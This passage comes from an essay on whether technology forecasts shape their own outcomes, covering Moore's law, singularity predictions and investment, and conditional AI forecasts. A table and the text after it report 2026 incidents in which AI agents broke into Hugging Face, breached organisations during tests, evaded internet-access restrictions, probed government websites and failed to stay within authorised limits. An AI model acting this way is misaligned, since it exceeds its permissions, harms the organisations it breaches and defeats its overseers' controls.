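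The target cannot explain the whole trend. By Kurzweil's figures, computing had been getting cheaper since about 1900, long before Moore's prediction. The target also could not overcome every physical obstacle. The 2001 roadmap projected that processor clock speeds would keep rising steeply, but they levelled off a few years later because faster chips became too hot. The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites could have happened because companies spent whatever it took to stay on schedule, but ordinary competition could have had the same effect.

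So the target probably helped keep progress regular, within physical limits. This weakens the support that Moore's law gives to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. If a trend holds partly because companies are trying to meet it, its regularity is weaker evidence that technology would follow the same curve without such a target.

### Whether singularity predictions attract money and talent

Singularity predictions have influenced some of the people who build AI. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has said that one of Kurzweil's books influenced him. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but if he was right, Yudkowsky helped to speed up work on superintelligence after spending years warning about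 it.

The size of the effect is much harder to establish. AI also attracted money because neural networks began to recognise images and translate text well, and investors would have noticed this without Kurzweil. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes the same difficulty in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as public forecasts. After Joe Biden's debate in 2024, the market probability that he would drop out of the race rose from 19% to 50% in about a day. But people had also seen the debate, so it was hard to tell how much the price itself influenced them. Separating the two effects would require something that moved the price without changing anything else.

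Investors do not have to believe the prediction to be influenced by it. Someone may buy shares in an AI company because she expects other people to believe the prediction and pay more for the shares later. Her money buys as many computers as a believer's would, but Harel would not count her purchase as a reaction to the prediction, because his definition requires belief.

Predictions can also affect how companies treat one another. Merton described two countries that think war is inevitable and arm against each other, which makes war more likely. If every AI company believes its rivals will build superintelligence whatever it does, none has much reason to wait. That belief could help cause the race it describes, and the race would then seem to confirm the belief.

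### The calls to slow down in 2026

Warnings about AI have often had little effect. In March 2023 the signers of an open letter asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading company did. Elon Musk, one of the signers, launched his own AI company a few months later. US Vice President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but this did not lead to a slowdown.

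In September 2026 the calls came from people running the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match that commitment and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down. The September paper by Hinton, Bengio and others was more specific, with its forecast for mid-2028.

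If no singularity comes in the next few years, believers may say that warnings about it prevented it. They would need to show that the warnings slowed anything down. Statements by the companies and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India describe what came before each of the main pauses.

| Pause or delay in 2026 | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls (7 August) | It could not rule out that the model would have "critical" hacking abilities |
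| OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks (described 31 August) | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI paused most remaining work in which its most capable models used tools (by 25 September) | An agent had evaded restrictions on its internet access on 20 September |
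| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |

The Associated Press linked the late September pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. On either account, the pause followed something that AI systems had already done. Only the first pause in the table followed a judgement about what a model might be able to do, and that judgement came less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face. None of the pauses followed a forecast that a singularity would arrive by a certain date.

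Years of warnings may still have made the companies quicker to notice these incidents and take them seriously. But the August pauses lasted weeks and affected only part of the work. A believer could use a two-week pause to excuse a forecast that was two weeks late, or perhaps a few months late if the pause disrupted other work, but not one that was ten years late.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

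The AI Futures Project deals with this problem by making its forecasts conditional on AI progressing "as fast as technically feasible". This is reasonable because people who know how quickly researchers could build superintelligence may have no idea whether governments will let them. The condition also lets forecasters publish a warning without guessing how people will react to it.

Making the forecast conditional can leave it untested. If companies slow down and superintelligence does not arrive, the forecast has not failed, because its condition did not hold. Popper thought that scientific predictions were normally conditional, but a physicist can recreate the conditions and repeat the experiment, whereas nobody can return to 2026 and rerun the AI industry at full speed.

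Suppose a believer gives superintelligence by 2030 a 60% chance if AI companies do not slow down and a 5% chance if they do, while a sceptic gives it 5% either way. If the companies do not slow down and superintelligence does not arrive by 2030, the odds favouring the believer's view over the sceptic's fall by more than half, because the believer gave this result a 40% chance and the sceptic gave it 95%. If the companies do slow down and it does not arrive, the odds do not change, because both gave that result a 95% chance, so it counts neither against the believer nor for the sceptic.

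Taken literally, the condition has probably never held, because companies run out of chips, test their models before release and obey export controls, all of which slow progress. Forecasters therefore have to say how much slowing the condition allows. This excuse is hard to use against the grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, which covers a period before the pauses of 2026. Later gradings will be easier to dispute unless the forecasters say in advance how far a pause of a given length should move their dates.

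Forecasters could also publish an unconditional forecast. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 without a slowdown and 15% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 40% chance, should give 36% overall (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.15). People can score that figure whether or not a slowdown happens. If she expects her announcement to make a slowdown more likely, she should account for that and look for a figure that will still be right after people have heard it.
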